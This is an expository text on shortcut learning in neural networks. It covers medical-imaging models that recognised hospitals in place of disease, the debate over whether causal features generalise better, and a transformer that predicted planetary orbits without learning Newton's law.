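Clinical experts had chosen the 46 features in the pneumonia models, so a researcher could check them one by one. Researchers can't check an X-ray this way because its individual pixels mean nothing alone. Scaled down to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for neural networks, an X-ray is a grid of 50,176 brightness values. The network combines these into its own features, which people can only identify indirectly. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated the danger by training networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer.

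### Beer, beans and X-ray machines

The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. There were more than 25,000, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Hill and colleagues used a simple convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image and combines the results layer by layer. Its AUC was 0.73 for predicting who avoided beer and 0.63 for predicting who avoided refried beans.

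Some press reports, including one by ZME Science, reported these figures as accuracy rates of 73% and 63%. Accuracy is the share of patients a model classifies correctly, and it depends on how common the habit is. If 80% of the patients drank beer, a model that predicted everyone did would be 80% accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Hill and colleagues ruled out chance, but they did not believe that their networks had found "a hidden truth about beans or beer" in people's knees. An X-ray contains a lot of information about where, when and how it was taken. ZME Science reports that networks could identify the clinic from the image with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. They could also predict the machine's manufacturer and the year of the X-ray. The position of labels, or of the black patches that hide a patient's details, can reveal the clinic. In an earlier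 conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinic with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinics.

An invented example shows how accurately a network can predict beer drinking by recognising only the clinic. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 100 people, and 70 patients avoid beer at the first clinic but only 30 at the second. The network will rank everyone at the first clinic as more likely to avoid beer than anyone at the second. Of all the pairs of an avoider and a drinker, it ranks 49% correctly and ties on 42%, which gives an AUC of 0.70.

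If men and women differ in how much beer they drink, and the network can tell a man's knee from a woman's, the part of its prediction based on sex might hold at a new hospital, but the part based on a clinic's labels would not. Both AUCs were measured on images from the same collection as the training images, so they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from each.

Processing the images before training did not solve the problem. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, calls attempts to eliminate these biases "only marginally successful". Hill explains in the statement that a network prevented from learning one such signal would learn another it had previously ignored.

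### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Six years earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had measured how much a shortcut of this kind can inflate a test score. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH's hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling program there also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

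A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking the images by hospital alone, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. When they tested the network on one hospital at a time, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained on images from only one of the hospitals did about as well at that hospital. Combining the data therefore raised the score mainly because the network could tell the hospitals apart.

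A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but removing it would not have been enough to hide the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and on average 36 of the regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Signals this widespread may also explain why image processing helped so little with the knee X-rays.

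To isolate the effect, they drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. The last two rows of the table come from this experiment.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both, with their real pneumonia rates | 0.931 | 0.815 |
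| Both, with pneumonia in 5% of patients at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, with 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When the rates were very unequal, its internal score rose by 0.16 and its Indiana score fell by 0.09. The fall is uncertain because the Indiana data include only 39 pneumonia images, but the gap between the internal score of 0.899 and the Indiana score of 0.641 is far too large to be chance. The network in the third row relied heavily on recognising the hospital, which made its internal score misleading. It still did better in Indiana than the networks trained at one hospital, so it had also learned something about pneumonia.

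### COVID-19 detectors

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the COVID images from one source and the non-COVID images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 COVID images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 NIH images without COVID. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

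The networks performed very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish images because both groups came from the same region. But networks trained on those images also did well on internal tests and badly on the other dataset.

The researchers considered whether the networks' complexity explained the drop, but the performance of simpler networks fell just as much. They also considered whether the Spanish images were harder to classify, since many of the papers' figures probably showed obvious cases of COVID, while some infected patients in Spain may have had normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when they counted only Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

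They then tested one suspected shortcut by swapping the left-right markers between an image with COVID and one without. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID by about a million in the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 in the other. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and no more than four had a greater effect on either image. They concluded that real signs of COVID accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

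### Why training favours shortcuts

A neural network starts with small random weights. At each training step, a computer works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce it. A metal token in the corner of an image looks much the same every time, so the network can learn to use it after a few small adjustments. Pneumonia varies in shape and position, so the network has to combine many weak clues before they lower the loss by much. The weights that respond to the token therefore grow first.

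Once they have grown, the network has less to learn from. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual loss on each image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Each image then pushes on the network's output with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 950 of 1,000 training images. At the start p is 0.5 for all of them, so the total push towards the real signs of disease is 500. A network that relies only on the shortcut does best by trusting it 95% of the time, which leaves

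950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95.

The push has fallen by about four fifths. If the shortcut were right for 990 images, the total would be about 20, and if it were right for all of them, the total would be almost zero. The network can also reduce the remaining error by memorising the exceptions, which doesn't help with new patients.

The shortcut also works on an ordinary test set, so testing there doesn't reveal the problem. A developer who chose between the last two networks in the table by internal AUC would pick the one that did worse in Indiana.

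LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a precise version of this for an artificial task. Each example consists of d numbers, all either 1 or −1. The correct label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random noise. Under the XOR rule, neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, so a network has to combine them, whereas it can use the third number directly.

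The theorem concerns a network with two layers that trains on fresh examples at every step. After roughly as much training as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, its accuracy is very likely to be

- at least 1 − 1/d^C on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, and
- at most 1/d^C on examples where it disagrees,

where C is a large constant. As d grows, the first accuracy approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. In the proof, the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. The network then fits most examples so well that learning slows down, which holds back the weights it would need for XOR.

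The result assumes that the fraction λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d, so that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare. It also assumes small starting weights, a wide enough network and large batches of examples. The theorem describes the network at only one stage of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if λ stays fixed, the network eventually learns XOR as well, while retaining the shortcut.

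The COVID dataset, which had no exceptions, resembles the case they proved. Zech and colleagues' data is closer to the case with a fixed λ, because it included thousands of Mount Sinai patients without pneumonia and more than a thousand NIH images with it. Both comparisons are loose, since real image networks have many more layers and X-rays are not lists of ones and minus ones.

### Detecting shortcuts

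Testing a model at a new hospital only exposes shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at new hospitals too. If either is related to COVID at both the original and new hospitals, the model's score at the new one will still partly reflect the shortcut. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. The network could then score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

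Researchers can also cover part of the image. If a network still predicts the disease when the relevant organ is hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) used this method and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the AUCs showed no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease. The paper warns that a network may use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye, which a map of the important regions would not show.

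A counterfactual edit is more specific. The researcher changes only the suspected feature and checks whether the prediction changes, as in the swap of left-right markers. This shows whether a network uses a correlation found in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this for programs that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They had a language model rewrite sentences to remove suspected patterns without changing the meaning, and counted a pattern as a shortcut only if the prediction changed. For example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction in a standard dataset, but that doesn't prove that a program trained on the dataset relies on the word. Of ten suspected patterns, one network used nine and another used six, although both were trained on the same data. Edits to X-rays are harder to check, because nobody can confirm by looking at the edited image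 that its medical meaning is unchanged.

### Reducing them

Better data is often the best remedy. Zech and colleagues closed the gap between internal and external scores by using data in which both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that just adding more images may not help, since the new images can contain the same shortcut.

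Other methods change the training. In group-weighted training, a developer divides the images into groups by diagnosis and shortcut, such as "pneumonia, NIH" and "no pneumonia, Mount Sinai". Group DRO, the best-known group method, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. A network that relies on which hospital an image came from does badly on NIH patients with pneumonia, so it has to use other features to reduce that group's loss.

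Retraining only the last layer takes less work. The developer keeps the features the network has already learned and refits the final weights on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. This works only if those features include the real signs of disease. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem suggests that they may not when exceptions to the shortcut are extremely rare. Their preliminary results for a fixed λ are more encouraging, because in that case the network developed separate parts for the shortcut and the real signal.

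Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared these two methods with three that use tools for explaining a network's decisions. To make the test realistic for medicine, they used few training images and a shortcut that matched the label in almost every image, including those used to choose settings. The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds edited images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Bender led the 2023 work that introduced this method, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

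Delzer and Bender also ran into practical obstacles. Four of the five methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Labelling images by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tried worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. The validation data contained so few exceptions that they could not reliably tell which version of a model was best. In some earlier benchmarks they cite, ordinary training did as well as the special methods.

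For text, Ravuru and Srivastava avoided some of the labelling work by forming the groups from patterns they had discovered. On a dataset of online comments, last-layer retraining with these automatic groups matched the 70.1% accuracy on the worst group that others had achieved with human labels. The knee X-rays would be much harder. Just five yes-or-no shortcuts and two possible outcomes make 64 groups, many of which would have few patients or none. Even after correction for those five shortcuts, the network could still use a sixth.

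### Large pretrained models

Many developers now take a large model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of medical images and adapt it to their own task. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to every task built on it. A hospital could then end up using a model that relies on a shortcut learned from data the hospital has never seen.

*RoentMod* (2026) offers some direct evidence. It used an image generator to add one disease at a time to chest X-rays with no signs of disease, then ran the edited images through existing models, including large pretrained ones. Adding one disease also raised the models' predictions for others. Some of this could be legitimate, since certain lung conditions often occur together, and the generator may have changed more than it was meant to. But a doctor checking for pneumonia needs a model that responds to pneumonia,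 and these results suggest that large-scale training does not guarantee that.

### When an invisible pattern is a real finding

Networks may also detect real signs of disease that radiologists miss. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* (2022) reports on 38 X-rays that a radiologist had read as normal, although laboratory tests confirmed that the patients had COVID. The model flagged 17 of them. The laboratory test is a good standard because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. But the 17 cases mean little without the false alarm rate, because a model that flagged 45% of normal-looking X-rays at random would have found about as many.

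A pattern is a real medical finding if the disease, or one of its causes, changes the body in a way the image records, and the network responds to that change. A high AUC within one dataset is weak evidence of this, since networks reached 0.73 when predicting beer drinking. Hill and colleagues argue that claims to have found new medical information in images should face a higher standard of proof.

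One useful test is to predict the outcome without the image, using only the hospital, machine, year, age and sex. For the pneumonia data, the hospital alone gave 0.861, so only the improvement from there to 0.931 could be due to anything in the lungs. A stricter test pairs patients who have the disease with patients who don't, matched by machine, year, sex and approximate age. A network that relied only on those variables would do no better than chance at telling the two apart. If it does better, including at hospitals with different equipment, a real sign of the disease is the more likely explanation. Researchers can then cover or edit the suspected area of the image to identify the sign.

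Matching works only for variables that someone has recorded. Zech and colleagues' network distinguished emergency patients from ward patients at Mount Sinai without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered how it did this only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed.

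## Sixteen prediction tasks where non-causal features helped

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models restricted to the causes of an outcome with models that used every available feature. They tested 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and found none where the restricted models predicted better in new settings. The restriction is a natural remedy for failures like that of the X-ray networks, which did worse at new hospitals because they had learned to recognise things other than disease. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a 2020 proposal to apply it in medicine by choosing predictors only from the causes of an illness, not its effects.

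### Why causes should carry over

The argument for predicting from causes starts from the idea that a mechanism produces every outcome from its direct causes and some noise. Other things can change without affecting this mechanism. If a virus makes people ill in the same way in two cities, a model that predicts severity from exposure should work in both. A model that uses body temperature may not, because people in one city may take more fever medicine.

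This reasoning leads to a guarantee about the worst case. Let f* be the predictor that follows the true mechanism. Then

error of f* in the new setting ≤ min over f of [max over Q of (error of f in setting Q)]

Q is any setting that someone could create by changing the features, by any amount, without changing the mechanism for the outcome. The right-hand side is the lowest worst-case error that any predictor f can achieve across these settings, and the error of f* never exceeds it.

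The guarantee assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and that the mechanism is the same in the new setting. It covers arbitrarily large changes in the features. If only small changes can occur, f* stays within the limit, but another predictor may have a lower worst-case error.

The earlier example of a cause C, an outcome Y and a symptom S shows why the size of the changes matters. If a predictor gives S a weight of w, its error includes w² times the noise variance of S. That variance has no upper limit, so the worst-case error is unlimited unless w is zero. Predicting from C alone always gives an error of 1. But a hospital wants good predictions for the patients it will see, who may be very different from the worst case.

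In most datasets, nobody knows for certain which features are causes. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, tries to get around this by comparing several training settings. It learns a transformation φ of the features and a predictor f that uses the result:

minimise R₁(f∘φ) + … + Rₘ(f∘φ), where f must be the best predictor from φ in each of the m settings

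Rᵢ is the average loss in setting i, and f∘φ means applying φ and then f. If the best weight for temperature differs between settings, φ has to discard temperature. An older method, invariant causal prediction, looks for every subset of features that has the same relation to the outcome in all the settings, and keeps only the features that appear in all of these subsets. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) report in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that this method often keeps no features.

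### How large a shift has to be

The C, Y, S example also shows exactly when the cause alone becomes the better predictor. In training, the noise in S had variance 0.1, and the best weights were 1/11 for C and 10/11 for S. Suppose the variance is v in the new setting and the weights stay the same. The prediction error is then (1/11) × the noise in Y − (10/11) × the noise in S, which has variance

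(1 + 100v) / 121.

This equals 1, the error from predicting with C alone, when v = 1.2, the twelvefold rise mentioned earlier. Dropping the symptom lowers the error only when v is above 1.2.

| Noise variance of S in the new setting | Error with C and S, old weights | Error with C alone | Error with C and S, weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
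| 2 | 1.66 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4.14 | 1 | 0.83 |

The last column, v/(1 + v), is the lowest error a developer could reach with plenty of data from the new setting. It stays below 1 because even a very noisy symptom contains some information. When v is above 1.2, the old model does worse than C alone because it gives the symptom too much weight, and new weights would fix that.

The symptom could also become less responsive to severity, for example because more patients take fever medicine. If its noise stays at 0.1, predicting from the cause alone is more accurate only when a one-unit rise in severity raises the symptom by less than about 0.31 units, down from 1. A change in the distribution of C doesn't affect either predictor's error, because C cancels out of both. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new setting only after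 a strong shift.

### The test on real data

Each of the 16 datasets covers several domains, meaning populations or places that differ in some known way. The income models were trained on data from parts of the United States outside New England and tested on data from New England. The unemployment models were trained on people with at least a high school diploma and tested on people without one.

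Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They labelled a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome, and anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it. In both cases, the reverse had to be hard to argue. The arguably causal features include the causal ones, those that plausibly affect the outcome, and those where the effect may run both ways.

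The diabetes task has 25 features, and its domains are racial groups. The four causal features are sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, and people often change their diet and exercise habits after a diagnosis. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely.

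| Task | All features | Arguably causal, including causal | Causal | Anti-causal | Approximate range of accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 | 95–96% |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 60–80% |

The ranges in the last column cover the results of the best models on each set of features and of always guessing the most common outcome. The choice of features mattered a great deal for income, but changed the results by only about one percentage point for diabetes and unemployment.

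The researchers compared boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed to withstand distribution shift, and five causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation. They tried 50 settings of each method on each set of features and chose between them using only data from the training domains. The main results covered about 42,000 models. The researchers then kept each chosen model unless another model using the same features did better in both the training domain and the new one. This last step uses the test results, so the scores are slightly optimistic, but it was applied equally to every set of features.

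In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. When the domain changed, these restricted models lost significantly more accuracy than the models with all the features in seven tasks. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they gave every patient the same prediction.

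Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. If a past stroke raised someone's estimated risk of diabetes from 10% to 30%, the model would still predict no diabetes, but together with other evidence the stroke could push the estimate past 50%.

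Programs that try to discover causes from the data didn't help either. The best known, the PC algorithm, found at least one cause in only four of 14 tasks. It listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although that number is an effect of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. A few did better than the full set, but only on the task of predicting whether a pupil at a new school would answer an online exercise correctly. All of these subsets left out one of the clearest causes in the study, the skill that the exercise tested (rounding, for example). The only exception to the main result therefore does not support a rule of keeping causal features.

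### Where the extra accuracy came from

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the 16 tasks and reported average accuracies. Each cell gives the figure for the training domains first, then the figure for the new domain.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2% / 69.9% | 84.8% / 76.7% | 85.2% / 77.0% |
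| Simple neural network | 80.5% / 69.7% | 81.9% / 73.8% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9% / 61.2% | 68.2% / 63.0% | 71.2% / 64.9% |

With boosted trees, adding the arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain by almost seven points, while adding the remaining, clearly non-causal features improved it by only 0.3. For the neural network, adding those remaining features slightly reduced accuracy in the new domain. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from features that may well be causes, such as obesity for diabetes. These averages come from a few random settings of each method without tuning, so they are rougher than the original results.

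Invariant risk minimisation did badly on every set of features. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theory behind such methods assumes many diverse training settings, and that nobody can check its conditions when there are only a few. Kostin and colleagues add that even when a method finds features with a stable relation to the outcome, those features may predict it only weakly.

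### Whether the causal features were stable

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) dispute what the test shows about causality. They looked at how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains in the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full models. The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulty with vision for public health insurance. It barely changed for many non-causal features, so it is not surprising that they helped.

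Machlanski and colleagues argue that a true causal mechanism should not change between domains, so either the labels were wrong or some confounders were not recorded. On this view, the study shows that its datasets do not meet the guarantee's assumptions. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, since they write that they question how realistic the assumptions are, not the mathematics.

But they also suggest that the effects themselves may differ from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did so much less in California. If such variation is common, the rule would fail even with perfect labels. Some of the changes may also be compatible with the guarantee, which concerns the relation between the outcome and all its causes together. The relation with a single cause can change because the other causes have become more or less common.

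To show that causal features can win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the formula

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise of variance 1,

where x is a causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, b is a list of fixed weights, and s controls how r relates to y. They trained linear models with s = 1. The model with all features predicted better when s was still 1 in the test, and the model using only x predicted better when s was −1.

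Using x alone can be more accurate even without a complete reversal. Suppose the features in r have variance 1 and are independent of x and of each other, and let B be the sum of the squared weights in b. The full model's error is then 1 + (1 − s)² × B, and the error of x alone is 1 + s² × B. The two are equal at s = 0.5, so x alone has the lower error once the other relation loses more than half its strength.

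The label "non-causal" is questionable here, because r appears in the formula that generates y, so changing r in the simulation would change y. The experiment shows the danger of relying on an unstable relation, whether or not it is causal. That fits the real datasets, where some of the features labelled causal were the unstable ones.

### Hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for why extra features help. An unrecorded confounder may be distributed differently in different domains. When predicting who receives food stamps, for instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives the stamps. The relation between income and food stamps then changes from state to state, even if income is a real cause. Other features that reflect the policies can partly stand in for them, so including these features makes the relations between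 the rest of the features and the outcome more stable.

In their simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within every domain, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that the outcome fell as the feature rose. The Berkeley admissions figures show the same kind of reversal. Adding a feature that depended on the hidden variable reduced the model's error in new domains.

The evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the outcomes and the relations between them all differed across domains. Shifting confounders would produce that pattern, but so would other changes, such as the same cause having different effects in different places. They used the language model GPT-4o to suggest examples of possible confounders.

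### Using a little data from the new setting

A developer who has even a few labelled cases from the new setting can test candidate models on them. Kostin and colleagues studied when this works for linear models. They give the example of predicting skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms, one of which looks different in people with different skin tones. A developer may not know whether the other symptom has changed too. If it hasn't, a model that uses the causes and that symptom can predict better than one that uses only the causes.

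They proved that the number of cases needed to choose reliably between two such models, whatever the method, is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new setting. In the C, Y, S example, Δ between the old model and C alone is 0.66 when the noise variance of S is 2, but only 0.08 when the variance is 1.3. At the lower variance, choosing reliably would take about eight times as many cases, although choosing the wrong model would also add much less error.

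Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of models worth testing. Fitting a new model takes a number of cases proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the extra error the developer will accept. If the list contains a good model that is clearly better than the others, the number of cases needed can be proportional to d alone. The benefit is greatest after large shifts, because these produce large differences between the models.

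The theory and the tests both support choosing features for prediction by how stable they are across the settings where people will use the model. Being a cause is one reason to expect a feature to be stable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Using all the features is a sensible default for the kinds of survey and administrative data in the 16 tasks. It is less safe where the data are likely to shift a lot, as with X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. Nastl and Hardt mention image datasets where causal methods have shown promise. They also cite hospital models whose accuracy fell sharply in 2008, when a new computer system changed how the hospital recorded measurements. The models lost much less accuracy when experts had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, though it isn't clear that these concepts are causes.

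### Why the results cannot guide treatment

All 16 tasks scored models on how often they matched recorded outcomes. Nobody changed a feature to see what would happen, so the scores don't show which changes would help. High blood pressure can help a doctor decide whom to test for diabetes, but if it is only an effect of the disease, lowering it will not prevent diabetes. A model restricted to causal features is not a safe guide to which changes would help either. Nastl and Hardt warn that the relations between their causal features and the outcomes may be confounded. For example, the link between education and diabetes could partly reflect childhood poverty.

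The tasks also leave out shifts that people cause by acting on a model's predictions. Nastl and Hardt name the pneumonia records as a case where causal methods may be needed, because the shift there would come from doctors sending asthma patients home. A model could pass a test on patients from another hospital or country where doctors treated asthma patients just as carefully, and still fail once doctors acted on its predictions.

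Adding a good predictor can make a model a worse guide to action. In the C, Y, S example, if the model is fitted to the cause C alone, C's weight equals its true effect. Adding the symptom S cuts that weight to one eleventh.

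## Predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity

Nobody knows the true causal formula for diabetes or unemployment, so Nastl and Hardt could not check whether an accurate model had found it. Planetary orbits make this check possible. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which gives very accurate positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

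F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravity is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between a planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. An astronomer can use the law to work out things that can't be determined from the shape of an ellipse, such as how an orbit would change if the sun lost half its mass. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that predicted orbits almost perfectly, but found that it did not apply Newton's law to new tasks.

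### Accurate positions and a probe for the law

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next position from the earlier ones. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would not move. At a hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

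To find out what the network had learned, they tested its inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern a learner tends to settle on when it has few examples and many patterns fit them. A physicist who thinks in terms of masses, positions and velocities should need only a few examples to learn a simple function of those quantities. The same should be true of a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics. The probe works as follows:

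1. List the quantities that determine an orbit under Newton's laws: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together they are the system's state.
2. Invent a new quantity by adding up these numbers with random weights, and calculate it for 100 points on simulated orbits.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, which means continuing its training so that it outputs the invented quantity.
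4. Repeat this with other random weights to get 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Run every copy on the same new orbits and record which pairs of orbits get similar outputs.

For two inputs i and j, the similarity is

I(i, j) = −average over the copies k of (fₖ(i) − fₖ(j))²,

where fₖ(i) is the output of copy k for input i. A value of zero means that every copy gives the two inputs the same output. The researchers calculated the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the network had a Newtonian bias, its values would have matched the oracle's. Instead, the copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

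Part of this mismatch may come from the data. A light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so a planet's positions give little information about its mass, which the oracle receives directly. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their paths. That network still did badly, even though they also made the test easier by fine-tuning it on two correct values from each orbit and asking only for the rest.

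### The implied formulas

The researchers also tested whether the network could predict force. They fine-tuned it on 1% of the true force values for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to five random samples of its outputs. In symbolic regression, a program searches through formulas built from simple operations, such as addition and sine, for one that fits the data.

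| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r, although the network could calculate it from the coordinates. For the network trained on pairs of similar bodies, the search returned m₁ / eʳ, which at least decreases with distance. The search program was adequate, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples of an oracle's predictions.

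Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on different rules for different slices of the data. The table is weak evidence for this further claim. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search program fitting irregular outputs may return a different odd formula each time. The formulas do show that the outputs don't follow Newton's law.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems. They also supplied 10 of the 450 force values for each system, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor. These models were trained on plenty of text about physics, so training on descriptions of a law doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it to unlabelled numbers.

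*From Kepler to Newton*, a simplified rerun of the orbit experiment, found a more orderly failure. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), networks that received a long series of past positions fitted ellipses to them, as Kepler had. A Newtonian model emerged only when the input was just the two latest positions. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

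next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

and the law of gravity gives the acceleration. A network with a longer record can extend the curve instead, which lowers the loss just as well. An ellipse is a general regularity, so the rerun supports the finding that accurate prediction did not produce Newton's law, but not the idea that a network must be using a patchwork of local rules.

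### Why a test score cannot reveal the law

Suppose a planet takes 360 days to complete a circular orbit. The rule "move one degree along the circle each day" and Newton's law predict the same positions, so they get the same score on any test of those positions. More data from undisturbed orbits won't distinguish them. They differ only on other questions, such as how strong the force is or where the planet would go after another star passed close by.

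Even a program that has learned nothing can score almost perfectly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

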